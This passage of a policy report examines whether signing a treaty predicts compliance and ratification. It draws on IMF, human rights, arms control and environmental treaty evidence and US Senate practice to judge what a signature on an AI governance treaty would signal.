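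They also had technical objections. The new model included a variable that almost perfectly predicted which countries had accepted, so it put the probability of acceptance above 0.999999 for 1,232 observations, which made its estimates unreliable. When Simmons and Hopkins reran the model with and without the correction for selection, the correction lowered the estimated effect from 13.7 to 9.8 points in the first year after a country's last restriction, and from 16.4 to 12.9 in the second. Most of the gap between 27 and 13 points came from other choices, including how each model handled time. They then matched countries that had accepted with similar countries that had not, and got results close to Simmons's original figure. Among the matched countries, the share with restrictions fell only from 70.5% to 65.9% in the four years before acceptance.

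Simmons and Hopkins make the stronger statistical argument. Their point about early compliance is harder to settle, because when a government removes restrictions and then accepts the treaty obligation, the data don't show which it decided to do first.

A government's commitment to a treaty helps predict its behaviour whether the treaty constrains it or it already intended to comply. But campaigners and diplomats deciding whether to press a reluctant government to sign need to know which matters more. If treaties mostly attract governments that already intended to comply, a signature on an AI treaty given under pressure, or because allies signed, will be a much weaker sign of compliance than the average signature.

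Selection also depends on the commitment being hard to make and damaging to break. Simmons and Hopkins expect that only governments that intend to comply will ratify, because ratifying requires a political coalition at home and breaking the promise later harms a government's reputation. A signature subject to ratification requires no coalition. Elsig and Milewicz found, across 52 treaties from 1990 to 2005, that states that had taken part in the negotiations were more likely to sign, though not necessarily to ratify. Some signatures therefore reflect little more than a state's presence at the talks. Taking part may still be informative, since Comstock found that states that joined treaties they had helped negotiate had better human rights practices than states that joined without negotiating.

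Even a binding commitment may constrain some governments more than others. Warren and co-authors, who also used matching, found that the effect of accepting Article VIII depended on whether the executive had since moved to the left or the right.

### Improvements that were already under way

Human rights have also improved for reasons unrelated to any treaty, and *Treaties and Human Rights* (Chilton and Posner, 2018) argues that researchers have often mistaken this trend for an effect of ratification. In later years, countries are more likely to have ratified a treaty and generally have better rights records, so a simple comparison will find a link even if ratification has no effect. The records also change slowly. On an index of state repression, countries' scores in 1980 explained 56% of the variation in their scores in 2000.

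Chilton and Posner graphed human rights scores for the ten years before and after states ratified the ICCPR, CEDAW and the Convention against Torture. Scores tended to start improving before ratification, and ratification did not appear to speed up the improvement. They then tested seven pairings of a treaty with a suitable human rights measure, each with five statistical models designed to allow for trends. Only five of the 35 estimates were positive and statistically significant.

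To check those five results, Chilton and Posner a thousand times gave each country a made-up ratification year, keeping the overall distribution of dates the same. Four of the results were no stronger than many produced by the made-up dates. The fifth, for CEDAW and women's political rights, was among the strongest 10% but not the strongest 5%. The check was justified because other researchers had added World Trade Organization (WTO) membership to published statistical models and found that it seemed to affect unrelated outcomes far more often than expected by chance.

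This evidence concerns ratification, so it does not directly refute Comstock. Chilton and Posner's graphs show women's rights improving before ratification, which would happen if governments changed their policies between signing and ratifying, but also if rights were already improving as part of a general trend. Repeating the exercise with made-up signature years would help to separate the two explanations. Until someone does that, the gains Comstock reports should count as suggestive at best.

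The CEDAW result that survived concerns women's political rights, and one of Comstock's measures of those rights was lower after signature. Both findings could be right if governments waited until ratification to improve political rights. But the results are so close to noise that it is more likely neither means much.

### The 2022 meta-analysis

The broadest evidence comes from a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman, a global health lawyer, and his colleagues. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman says the team spent ten years on the work, searching 11 databases and going through 24,096 records to find 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. Only 82 were good and detailed enough to combine statistically. His co-author Mathieu Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?* that the analysis covered 53 treaties.

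The studies measured different outcomes, such as child labour and migration, so the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which expresses how far a result is from zero relative to its uncertainty. The Z-statistic shows whether a treaty had a detectable effect, but not how large the effect was in practice.

Only treaties on trade and finance consistently did what governments had intended. The researchers found no measurable benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security, and some may have done harm. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, single out the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the studies linked to worse human rights practices and more child labour. They suggest that repressive governments gain diplomatic rewards for signing and face few consequences for breaking their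 promises. Selection could also produce this pattern if governments with bad records sign to improve their image.

Outside trade and finance, the only design choice that seemed to help was an enforcement mechanism, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Treaties negotiated in economic organisations did better than those from UN agencies. There were also signs that treaties did worse as the number of countries negotiating them grew, perhaps because larger groups water down the text until everyone can accept it.

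For an AI treaty, these averages are a rough ceiling on what to expect. A treaty that asks governments to report on large models, with no penalty for failing to do so, belongs to a class with no measurable average effect, even though that class includes treaties that states had ratified and brought into force. States that have only signed would normally be under even less pressure, because any penalties would not yet apply to them, although some might prepare early if they expected penalties later. The averages also hide differences between treaties, and some treaties had too little good research to show whether they had an effect.

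Studies that measured a treaty's impact from signing found larger effects than studies that measured it from ratification, and those that measured it from entry into force found none. This seems to favour signatures, and Poirier and Hoffman take it as a sign that treaties work mainly by getting governments used to new norms during negotiation and signing, and less through later legal steps.

The selection effect is another possible explanation. If governments change their policies around the time they sign, for whatever reason, a study that starts at signature will pick up the change, while one that starts at ratification will miss most of it. Similarly, many IMF members removed their restrictions before they accepted Article VIII. The studies in the meta-analysis also dealt with different treaties, so the comparison between stages is partly a comparison between subjects. The finding therefore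 doesn't show that signature does more than ratification, but it does support looking for policy changes early.

### What could work for AI

Investors are the least promising source of pressure. Governments benefit from investment treaties and Article VIII by promising to protect people's money, whereas a treaty that limits AI training could reduce the value of the companies it covers. Shareholders in those companies might well prefer a government that signs and never legislates. A country could sign to attract AI businesses by showing that its rules will be stable and similar to those elsewhere, but Egger and Pfaffermayr's results suggest that businesses would wait for the actual rules.

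Activists could use an AI treaty that protects identifiable people much as they used CEDAW. Someone refused a job or loan by an automated system can complain to a court or a newspaper, and a campaign group can cite the government's signature. American states and cities could copy the treaty's provisions into their own law, within the limits of their powers, without waiting for the Senate. A cap on training compute would be much harder to campaign on, because a training run that exceeds it may not harm anyone in particular and outsiders may not know that it took place. Activists also need freedom to organise, so this strategy would be weak in China.

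Reciprocity, where each government keeps its promise in return for others keeping theirs, is the most likely reason for a signatory to act early. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains why it works better in some fields than others. WTO members exchange trade concessions, and one member can bring a claim against another that breaks its word. Human rights treaties involve no such exchange, because a government loses little when another government mistreats its own citizens. In disarmament, every state has an interest in every other state's compliance, so treaties rely on independent inspection.

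A treaty limiting dangerous AI training would resemble a disarmament treaty more than a trade agreement, because each government would want proof that its rivals' laboratories were complying before it restrained its own. The treaty's inspectors would not normally start work until it entered into force, so before then a government could win trust only through steps that outsiders can see, such as publishing a statute or giving a regulator the power to enter data centres. The United States and China might each take such steps to persuade the other to ratify, but neither is likely to regulate its companies to persuade a small country's parliament.

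Smaller countries could be in the same position as the developing countries that Baccini and Urpelainen studied. If an AI treaty offered them something they wanted, such as access to advanced chips or powerful models, they would have a reason to pass the laws that mattered to richer signatories, and to do so before those signatories voted on ratification. Negotiators could strengthen the incentive by offering the chips only to states that had already passed an implementing law.

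## Arms control treaties that were observed without ratification

The United States largely observed three nuclear treaties for years before ratifying them, or without ever doing so. SALT II capped American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited the size of underground nuclear tests, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions. These are well-known successes, so they can show why a signatory holds back, but not how often. The governments also had reasons for restraint unrelated to their signatures, and they could monitor each other from a distance.

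### SALT II, 1979 to 1986

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. It limited launchers (missile silos, submarine missile tubes and heavy bombers), with lower ceilings for missiles that carry several warheads aimed at different targets. The overall ceiling below comes from the treaty text in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. Most of the other figures come from Ronald Reagan's statement of 27 May 1986, published by the Reagan Library (1986).

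| What the ceiling covered | Ceiling | United States in 1979 | Soviet Union in 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, then 2,250 from 1981 | About 2,300 | About 2,500 |
| Launchers for multiple-warhead missiles, plus bombers with cruise missiles | 1,320 | About 1,050 | About 750 |
| Launchers for multiple-warhead missiles, on land and at sea | 1,200 | About 1,050 | About 750 |
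| Launchers for multiple-warhead missiles on land | 820 | 550 | About 600 |

Each side checked compliance with its own satellites, radars and listening posts instead of inspectors, and the treaty prohibited interference with them and deliberate concealment. The negotiators chose limits that these methods could check. Satellite images could show how many silos a country had but not how many warheads each missile carried, so the ceilings applied to launchers. If a country had ever tested a type of missile with several warheads, every launcher for that type counted against the lower ceilings. This limited the number of warheads only loosely. Reagan complained that Soviet ballistic missile warheads had risen from about 7,000 to more than 9,000 while the launchers stayed within those ceilings.

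After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter asked the Senate to set SALT II aside. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, Carter and later Reagan still agreed to comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement.

In 1985 a new Trident submarine was about to take the United States over the unratified SALT II treaty's limit of 1,200 launchers for multiple-warhead missiles, so Reagan had the navy dismantle an older submarine, the USS Sam Rayburn. He retired two more in 1986, but their reactor cores were running out and the navy had long planned to scrap them. Soviet forces had by then grown to within a few launchers of that limit, and of the limit of 820 for land-based launchers of such missiles, without passing either. This is the best evidence that the limits influenced Soviet decisions. But the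 Soviet Union never met the overall ceiling of 2,250 launchers, which would have required scrapping about 250. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, therefore overstates Soviet compliance when it says both states honoured the agreement until 1986.

Reagan ended the policy of observing the unratified SALT II treaty in a May 1986 statement. He cited Soviet violations, including the SS-25, a second new type of land-based missile when the treaty allowed only one, and the encryption of test data that American listening posts relied on. The Soviet government said the SS-25 was an update of an older missile. Reagan also objected that the treaty codified a build-up and would have expired at the end of 1985 even if the Senate had approved it. A White House memo published by the State Department's Office of the Historian records his tentative decision to scrap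 two old submarines at once and exceed the treaty's 1,320 ceiling in November. The Air Force exceeded it that month by equipping its 131st B-52 bomber with cruise missiles.

According to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, the United States still offered some restraint in July 1986, telling the Soviet Union that it would not deploy more launchers or ballistic missile warheads than the Soviets did unless the threat changed significantly.

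Signing SALT II helped mainly by giving both governments agreed limits that they did not have to renegotiate. Both wanted to avoid an unlimited arms race while they negotiated a successor, and satellites let each see whether the other was complying. The interim obligation cannot explain the last eleven months of compliance, because the treaty's term had expired. By then, only a presidential policy that depended on Soviet conduct held the United States to the ceilings.

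### The 150-kiloton limit, 1974 to 1990

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It prohibited underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, starting at the end of March 1976. In the months before, the United States fired several tests well above the coming limit. Both governments then announced that they would observe the limit until the treaty was ratified, which happened in 1990.

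They spent much of that time arguing about whether the Soviet Union was cheating. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, a collection of posts by arms control analysts, describes the treaty as stuck in "Senate limbo" under Reagan because of this dispute. American seismologists estimated the size of Soviet tests from shock waves recorded abroad, using a formula based largely on tests in Nevada, where the rock weakens the waves. The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, lies on older, colder rock that carries them better, so the same explosion looked larger there. Without a correction, some Soviet tests appeared to be far above 150 kilotons.

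The Reagan administration told Congress that the Soviet Union had probably violated the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's 150-kiloton limit. Many seismologists disagreed, and in 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with compliance. That conclusion has held up better, because most of the apparent excess disappears when the yield estimates are corrected for the geology of the Soviet test site.

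A protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to exchange geological data, and the yields of past tests for calibration, when they exchanged their instruments of ratification. This was too late to help, because US senators did not want to approve a limit they could not verify, and the data would have helped verify it. The two governments got around this in 1988 with the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each let the other's scientists set up instruments at its test site and measure an explosion directly. A new protocol in 1990 provided for measurements of this kind, and both countries ratified the treaty that year.

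Of the three treaties, this one gives the strongest evidence that signing made a difference. Neither country had stopped large tests on its own before 1974, so the limit came from the treaty and not from an earlier moratorium. But both countries gave up little by accepting it, because more accurate missiles had reduced the need for very large warheads and designers could test a big weapon at reduced power.

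### The comprehensive test ban

Most of the nuclear powers had stopped testing before they signed the CTBT. The Soviet Union's last test was in 1990, Britain's in 1991 and America's in September 1992. Congress enacted a moratorium the following month. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), the law prohibits underground tests after 30 September 1996 "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date". Bill Clinton signed the treaty on 24 September 1996, so the signature confirmed a US policy already four years old. The treaty is more likely to have affected China, which went on testing during the negotiations and stopped in July 1996, weeks before it signed.

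American law stopped prohibiting nuclear tests in 1998, when India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons. In October 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48. The United States still did not test, because successive presidents kept the moratorium as policy.

The United States had good reasons to observe the nuclear test ban treaty without ratifying it. By its own count, it had already carried out 1,054 tests, and it now maintains its warheads through computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, argues that renewed testing would help Russia and China more, because they have less test data and weaker computing tools. American support for the ban also had diplomatic value. The Arms Control Association considers it crucial to the 1995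 decision to extend the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely.

India and Pakistan have refrained from nuclear testing without signing the CTBT, under moratoria they declared after their 1998 tests. Of the 44 states that must ratify the treaty before it can enter into force, only India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed, and they are also the only countries that have openly tested since it opened for signature. This pattern would appear even if signing changed nothing, because countries that want to test are less likely to sign.

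Although the treaty is not in force, its signatories set up a commission in Vienna that runs a worldwide network of seismic and other monitoring stations. The network detected North Korea's nuclear tests. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, says in the association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the network works better than the negotiators expected. But inspectors cannot visit a suspicious site until the treaty enters into force, and in October 2026 nine of the 44 required ratifications were still missing.

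Russia's ratification is one of the nine still missing, because Russia revoked it in November 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service. The treaty had never entered into force, so only the interim obligation bound Russia before the revocation, and it still binds Russia as a signatory. There is no public evidence that the revocation changed what Russia did at its test site. American accusations that Russia had conducted very small tests date from 2019, before the revocation.

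### The threat to resume testing

On 30 October 2025 Donald Trump announced that the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. Three days later Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the tests would be "non-critical explosions", according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing* (2025). Such tests would be compatible with the CTBT. In November the United States cast the only vote against a UN resolution calling for the CTBT to enter into force, with 168 countries in favour and three abstaining, according to IPS's *US Stands Alone Defying UN Vote on Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2025). The administration has also said it will not ask the Senate to approve the treaty, according to Kimball (2025), but the United States remains a signatory.

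In February 2026 American officials accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, with a force of about 10 tons of TNT, less than a thousandth of the Hiroshima bomb. China denied it. *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Kimball, 2026) reports that the treaty's monitoring body and independent seismologists found the data inconclusive. Later that month Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said the United States was ready to match such tests (Tandon, 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*). Yet in March his superior, Thomas DiNanno, told senators that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like, according to the Indian news site ThePrint.

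Preparations for explosive tests have continued. An internal planning document from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, set a deadline of the end of 2028 for carrying out Trump's order. *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization* (Salem, 2026) reported that in August Yeaw was still defending the preparations. On 30 September the agency set off a chemical explosion underground in Nevada, which NNSA (2026) described as a way to improve the detection of small nuclear tests. A week later CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) reported that the two governments were discussing visits to each other's nuclear laboratories, which China first proposed. Kimball said on 9 October that no state was openly violating the treaty.

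In the disputes over the 150-kiloton limit and China's alleged test, governments agreed about what they could measure well and disagreed about what they could barely measure. Nobody accuses Russia or China of a large test, because stations around the world would record one. If the American accusations are true, the ban has stopped both countries only from tests large enough that they expected to be caught. If the accusations are false, weak verification has still given the United States a reason to abandon a restraint that served it well.

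### Which conditions carry over to AI

In all three cases the governments were limiting themselves. Reagan could order the navy to cut up a submarine, and Clinton could leave the Nevada test site idle, without a company's agreement. Presidents usually need a statute to restrict private developers, so a president is unlikely to be able to apply an unratified treaty to commercial AI for years by policy alone, as happened with SALT II.

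The 1992 moratorium on nuclear testing is a better model, because Congress imposed it by ordinary law, without a treaty. A statute usually takes 60 votes in the Senate and a majority in the House, while ratification takes 67 votes in a full Senate. Congress could also copy the condition in the 1992 law, so that a limit on American developers lapses if a foreign developer exceeds it. The condition depends on detecting breaches, which is much harder for AI. An underground nuclear test sends waves through the earth, and a missile silo stays visible for years. Satellites can find a large data centre and its power supply, but the images do not show whether the computers inside are training a new model or serving customers. A company could also split the work between several sites.

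AI negotiators could do as the SALT II negotiators did and limit something that outsiders can count, such as advanced chips or the power capacity of data centres. Developers would then probably get more out of each chip, much as the Soviet Union put more warheads on its permitted launchers, and the most dangerous capabilities could grow even if everyone respected the limit.

Closer checks need access to the buildings, and the nuclear treaties show the danger of waiting until ratification to grant it. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty was delayed for years by an argument that shared data could have shortened, and the CTBT's inspectors cannot visit the site of the alleged Chinese test. An AI treaty could avoid this by starting trial inspections at signature. The United States and China might each open one government-run data centre to the other's engineers, as the United States and the Soviet Union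 did with their nuclear test sites in 1988. Signatories could also pay for a monitoring body before the treaty enters into force, as the CTBT's signatories have done. Private data centres would be harder to include, because their owners would have to agree or be compelled by law.

National interest may also discourage a country from observing an AI treaty before ratifying it. The test ban favours the United States because it preserves a lead in test data that rivals cannot now match. A cap on training compute would stop the leading country at a level that others could still reach, so the leader would have the most to lose from observing it early. It would do so only if it feared the technology itself, or an uncontrolled race, more than it valued its lead. Those fears existed in the nuclear case, and some governments may come to share them about AI.

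A pause in AI training could also end with less warning than a pause in nuclear testing. The United States expects to need 24 to 36 months to resume nuclear testing after a president orders it, which gives other countries time to negotiate. A company that already has the chips and data could begin a prohibited training run within days. Signatories would therefore have little reason to trust a pause they could not monitor, and developers would have a strong reason to start their largest runs before the limit took effect, as American weapons designers did with large nuclear tests before March 1976.

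## How often a signature leads to ratification

Most states that sign a multilateral treaty eventually ratify it, though some take decades. For AI, the most important exception is the United States, where a minority of senators can block a treaty and a Senate committee can go years without acting on one.

Roughly four in five of the 99 countries that signed CEDAW, the women's rights convention, ratified it within five years, though the United States still has not. The Council on Foreign Relations counts 189 parties to CEDAW, so at least 90 countries joined without signing first. The lack of a signature is therefore poor evidence that a country will stay out.

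By 2018, Israel was the only country that had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention but not ratified it. Most of the other signatories had no chemical weapons to give up. Ratifying an AI treaty would be similarly easy for most countries, because only a few host companies that train the most powerful models. The treaty could therefore gain a hundred ratifications without limiting any leading developer.

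### Environmental treaties

Nazarova (2022), in *Essays on International Environmental Agreements*, measured how quickly 203 countries ratified 52 environmental treaties between 1975 and 2017. The main model covers 2,372 cases, each pairing one country with one treaty, and 87% ended in ratification. That share includes countries that never signed. The share was 89% for treaties open to every country and 81% for those with restricted membership.

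After controlling for income, trade, democracy and the time to the next election, Nazarova estimated that a signatory that had not yet ratified was 49% more likely to do so on any given day than a country that had not signed (a hazard ratio of 1.49).

The 49% increase is relative, so signing does not add 49 percentage points to the chance of ratification. If a country that has not signed has a 1% chance of ratifying in any month and a signatory has a 1.49% chance, 45% of non-signatories and 59% of signatories would ratify within five years. After twenty years the figures would be 91% and 97%, so in this example signing mostly makes ratification happen sooner.

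The table shows the percentage by which signing raised the rate of ratification. This effect varied more between rich and poor countries than between types of treaty. An electoral cycle runs from one national election to the next.

| Group | All signatures | Signed in the same electoral cycle as the treaty's adoption | Signed in a later cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries and treaties | 49% | 53% | 44% |
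| Lower-income countries | 56% | 59% | 62% |
| Higher-income countries | 27% | 30% | 20%, not statistically significant |
| Treaties open to every country | 52% | 54% | 47% |
| Treaties with restricted membership | 45% | 57% | 40% |

Nazarova explains the gap between rich and poor countries by citing Cazals and Sauquet (2015), who argued that rich countries often see an environmental treaty as an economic burden, much like a new tax. Rich countries are also mostly democracies, where public debate can slow ratification. Governments with large AI companies would probably also see a treaty limiting those companies as an economic burden, so 27% is a better guide to their behaviour than 49%.

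Nazarova interprets the weak result for late signatures in rich countries as "cheap talk" by governments that did not negotiate the treaty. The evidence for this is thin. The 95% confidence interval for the 20% estimate runs from about 7% slower to 54% faster, so the true effect could easily be as large as the 30% estimated for early signatures. Nazarova's own tests found no significant difference between early and late signatures in any group.

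The electoral measure is also crude. It records whether an election took place between the treaty's adoption and the signature, but the same government may have won. Nazarova did not measure whether the government changed after signing, so the thesis cannot show what happens when a new government takes office after its predecessor has signed.

The 49% estimate also doesn't show how the relationship changed over time. Nazarova used a Cox proportional hazards model, which assumes a constant hazard ratio, but the data violated that assumption. When Nazarova let the ratio change, it started at about 3.7 on the day of adoption and fell steadily, to about 3.1 after one year and 1.6 after five. After 2,886 days, or nearly eight years, it dropped below 1, meaning that signatories that had not yet ratified were less likely to do so than countries that had never signed.

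The eight-year figure is rough, because the model forces the ratio to fall by the same percentage every day. The decline itself is plausible, since keen signatories ratify early and those that remain after several years mostly face obstacles at home. A recent signature on an AI treaty is therefore a good sign, but one still unratified after ten years probably has little predictive value.

Nazarova concludes that signing makes ratification more likely. But governments already inclined to ratify may also be more likely to sign, which could produce the same result, so a reluctant government's signature probably raises the ratification rate by less than 49%.

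### Why governments sign treaties they do not ratify

Elsig and Milewicz, in *The Politics of Treaty Signature*, trace many signatures to the diplomats who negotiated the text. Diplomats who have spent years on a treaty want it to succeed, especially if it contains wording they proposed. They also trade concessions and feel some obligation to honour the bargain. So they advise their governments to sign, but they have little influence over the parliaments, opposition parties and interest groups that decide whether to ratify.

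Elsig and Milewicz counted the delegates each country sent to the talks on 13 prominent treaties. Each extra delegate raised the rate of signing by 1.5% to 5.3%, depending on the controls, but had no reliable effect on ratification. Countries may send more delegates to talks on treaties they care more about, but if that fully explained the higher signing rate, larger delegations should predict ratification too.

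Across all 52 treaties in the study, established Western democracies dominated the top ten for signing, but the new democracies of Eastern Europe led the ranking for ratification. Countries with common law systems, which include the United States and Britain, were slower both to sign and to ratify.

States sign security treaties especially quickly. Elsig and Milewicz, who include treaties on crime and diplomatic relations in this category, found that states signed them at a rate 37% to 56% higher than human rights treaties and more than twice as high as environmental treaties. States ratified them at a rate only 18% or 19% higher than human rights treaties and about 45% higher than environmental ones. In the three months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, signatories to a convention against financing terrorism rose from 42 to 131, but many of them were slow to ratify. A serious AI accident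 could produce a similar rush to sign an AI treaty.

Even a treaty between two countries may not be ratified quickly. Haftel and Thompson (2013) found that many bilateral investment treaties remain unratified after signature. Governments were most likely to misjudge the obstacles to ratification when political systems were unpredictable and when they could not easily see what might block the treaty in the partner country. A treaty between the United States and China could face both problems, because control of the US Senate can change every two years and outsiders see little of how Chinese leaders make decisions.

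### How other countries' signatures influence a legislature

A legislature asked to ratify a treaty may not know whether the problem is serious, and may suspect its own government of exaggerating. *Signaling by Signature* (Hugh-Jones, Milewicz and Ward, 2016) argues that signatures from several well-informed countries can persuade the legislature that the problem is serious. In its data on 126 environmental agreements, ratification was more likely when the signatories included countries with a high level of general knowledge or expertise on the issue.

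Legislators can treat governments' signatures as evidence that a problem is serious. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that it is, and that a well-informed government signs 80% of the time if the problem is serious and 40% of the time if it is not. One such signature should raise their estimate to 46%, and three should raise it to 77% if the governments decided independently. A signature should not change their estimate if the government would have signed either way, for example because its diplomats were attached to the text.

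AI expertise is concentrated in the countries with the leading companies. If one of those governments signed a treaty limiting its own industry, legislators elsewhere would have good reason to take the danger seriously. But the environmental result may partly reflect power, because countries with scientific expertise also tend to be rich enough to press others to join.

Nazarova reports that Wagner (2016) found countries were more likely to ratify the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, when their main trading partners had already done so. Economists have a reason to expect the opposite. Once many countries protect the environment, another country can benefit without contributing, so each ratification might discourage the next. Beron and colleagues (2003) had found no significant effect of trade pressure for the same treaty.

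### American treaties waiting in the Senate

The United States joined a record 105 multilateral treaties in the 1990s but only 62 in the following decade, according to *An Empirical Look at U.S. Treaty Practice* (Buys, 2014). The decline continued under Barack Obama, who sent the Senate 38 treaties in eight years. The Senate approved 15 of them during his presidency and six more in the first years after he left, according to Just Security's *The Death of Article II Treaties?*. Those 21 approvals are 55% of the treaties he submitted, a figure that excludes any he signed but never submitted.

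Many of the treaties that pass are uncontroversial. Opinio Juris' *President Obama Calls out the Senate on Treaties* (2016) noted that all four treaties the Senate had approved since 2012 concerned fish. A treaty that limits some of the country's most valuable companies would face far more opposition, so 55% is a high starting estimate of its chances.

The United States signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in September 2024, but by August 2026 neither Joe Biden nor Donald Trump had sent it to the Senate. That month, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's public list, *Treaties*, had only one entry for the Congress that began in January 2025, a legal assistance treaty with the United Arab Emirates. It was dated 14 January 2025, six days before Trump returned to office, and the list recorded no later action on any treaty. If the list is complete, Trump sent the Senate no treaties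 in the first 19 months of his second term.

The committee's list mixes pending treaties with finished ones and gives no total. Legis1, a website that covers Congress, reports that dozens are pending. The oldest is a convention on the freedom to form trade unions, which reached the Senate in August 1949. A 2023 agreement on protecting marine life in the high seas has been pending since December 2024. The Senate has had the Law of the Sea Convention since 1994, and a July 2025 resolution urging its approval went to the same committee, according to Congress Docket's *S.Res. 331* (2025).

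Treaties can wait this long because, unlike ordinary bills, they do not expire at the end of each two-year Congress. A treaty stays with the Senate until senators vote on it or return it to the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) explains that the Foreign Relations Committee can approve a treaty, oppose it, send it on without a recommendation or do nothing. If the committee approves a treaty but the Senate does not finish considering it before the Congress ends, the treaty returns to the committee, which has to start again.

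### The effect of the two-thirds rule

A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, which means 34 can block it when all 100 vote. No party has held two-thirds of the seats since the 1960s, so a president almost always needs votes from the other party. In December 2012 the Senate voted 61 to 38 in favour of a UN convention on the rights of people with disabilities, which Obama's administration had signed in 2009. The treaty failed because it needed 66 votes.

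Defeats like this are rare, because presidents and senators usually avoid votes they expect to lose. *Clearing Out the Bulging Treaty In-Box*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, says that administrations have historically held back treaties when they believed the Senate would refuse consent. Once a treaty reaches the Senate, its supporters may prefer delay to defeat. The committee approved CEDAW in 1994 and again in 2002, but the full Senate has never voted on it. The two-thirds rule has therefore stopped far more treaties than the Senate has voted down.

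The rule also makes it hard to clear the backlog. Disposing of a treaty by postponing it indefinitely takes a two-thirds vote too, according to the Congressional Research Service. A treaty that half the Senate supports can therefore stay there for decades, because neither side has the votes to approve or dispose of it.

Even a treaty with broad support needs time on the Senate floor. Senators often agree unanimously to skip stages such as the separate debate on the treaty's text, but a single objection can force them to go through each one. When all senators are present, ending a filibuster takes fewer votes than approving a treaty, so a filibuster mainly delays a treaty. The Senate received a tax treaty with Chile by 2012 and approved it only in June 2023.

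A simple majority of senators can change what ratification would mean for companies by attaching a reservation or declaration to the Senate's consent. The majority could insist, for example, that an AI treaty have no domestic force until Congress passes a law. Supporters who need 67 votes would have a strong reason to accept such a condition.

Presidents increasingly make international agreements without the Senate. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, lists the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and a 2025 arrangement to transfer people to El Salvador as likely examples of agreements that are not legally binding. A president who wanted international limits on AI could do the same, and there would be nothing to ratify. If the president instead signed a treaty that needed the Senate's consent, it would go to the Foreign Relations Committee, which keeps every treaty now pending there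 when the next Congress begins in January 2027.

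## How governments withdraw from treaties and cancel signatures

Even if the Senate approved an AI treaty, a later president could probably withdraw the United States without asking the Senate. Cancelling a signature is easier and takes only one letter. Both steps are rare across all treaties, but the United States has left nuclear arms treaties at a much higher rate. Those treaties are the closest model for a limit on AI training.

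### The rules on leaving

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may withdraw in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. Under Article 56, a state may not leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties intended to allow exit or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. A state that relies on either exception must give at least twelve months' notice.

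In 1997, North Korea announced that it was leaving the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN committee that monitors the covenant replied that no party could leave. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization (WHO) after the Second World War, although neither organisation's founding treaty has an exit clause. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, notes that the countries that left the two organisations all returned within a few years and accepted the official position that they had only stopped taking part for a while.

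Most modern treaties have an exit clause, which usually requires only advance notice. Some also bar exit for the first few years or allow it only at fixed intervals. Few require a reason, with arms control treaties the main exception. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against nuclear missiles, let either side leave if it decided that "extraordinary events" had "jeopardized its supreme interests". Because each side made that judgment itself, the clause required a public explanation but could not prevent withdrawal.

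According to Helfer, when a treaty is easy to leave, more governments join and they promise more, but each has less reason to invest in complying because the others may leave. This trade-off would be acute for an AI treaty, because neither the United States nor China would be likely to accept a ban on leaving, and neither would want to hold back its own laboratories if the other could resume restricted work at short notice.

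Withdrawing from a treaty ends only a state's future duties under it. The Philippines left the International Criminal Court (ICC) in March 2019, but in March 2025 its police arrested former president Rodrigo Duterte on the court's warrant, for killings that took place while the country was a member. A state also usually cannot drop one article of a treaty and keep the rest. Some Caribbean governments tried to get around this by leaving a human rights treaty and rejoining it with a reservation on the death penalty.

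The rules on treaty withdrawal do not apply to a signature that still needs ratification. A government can cancel it by sending a note to the depositary, and does not have to give advance notice or a reason.

### Who may withdraw for the United States

The US Constitution sets out how the country makes treaties but not how it leaves them. In the nineteenth century, presidents often worked with Congress to end treaties. In December 1845, for instance, James Polk asked Congress for authority before ending an agreement with Britain over the Oregon territory. During the twentieth century, presidents increasingly ended treaties alone, and Congress seldom objected as a body.

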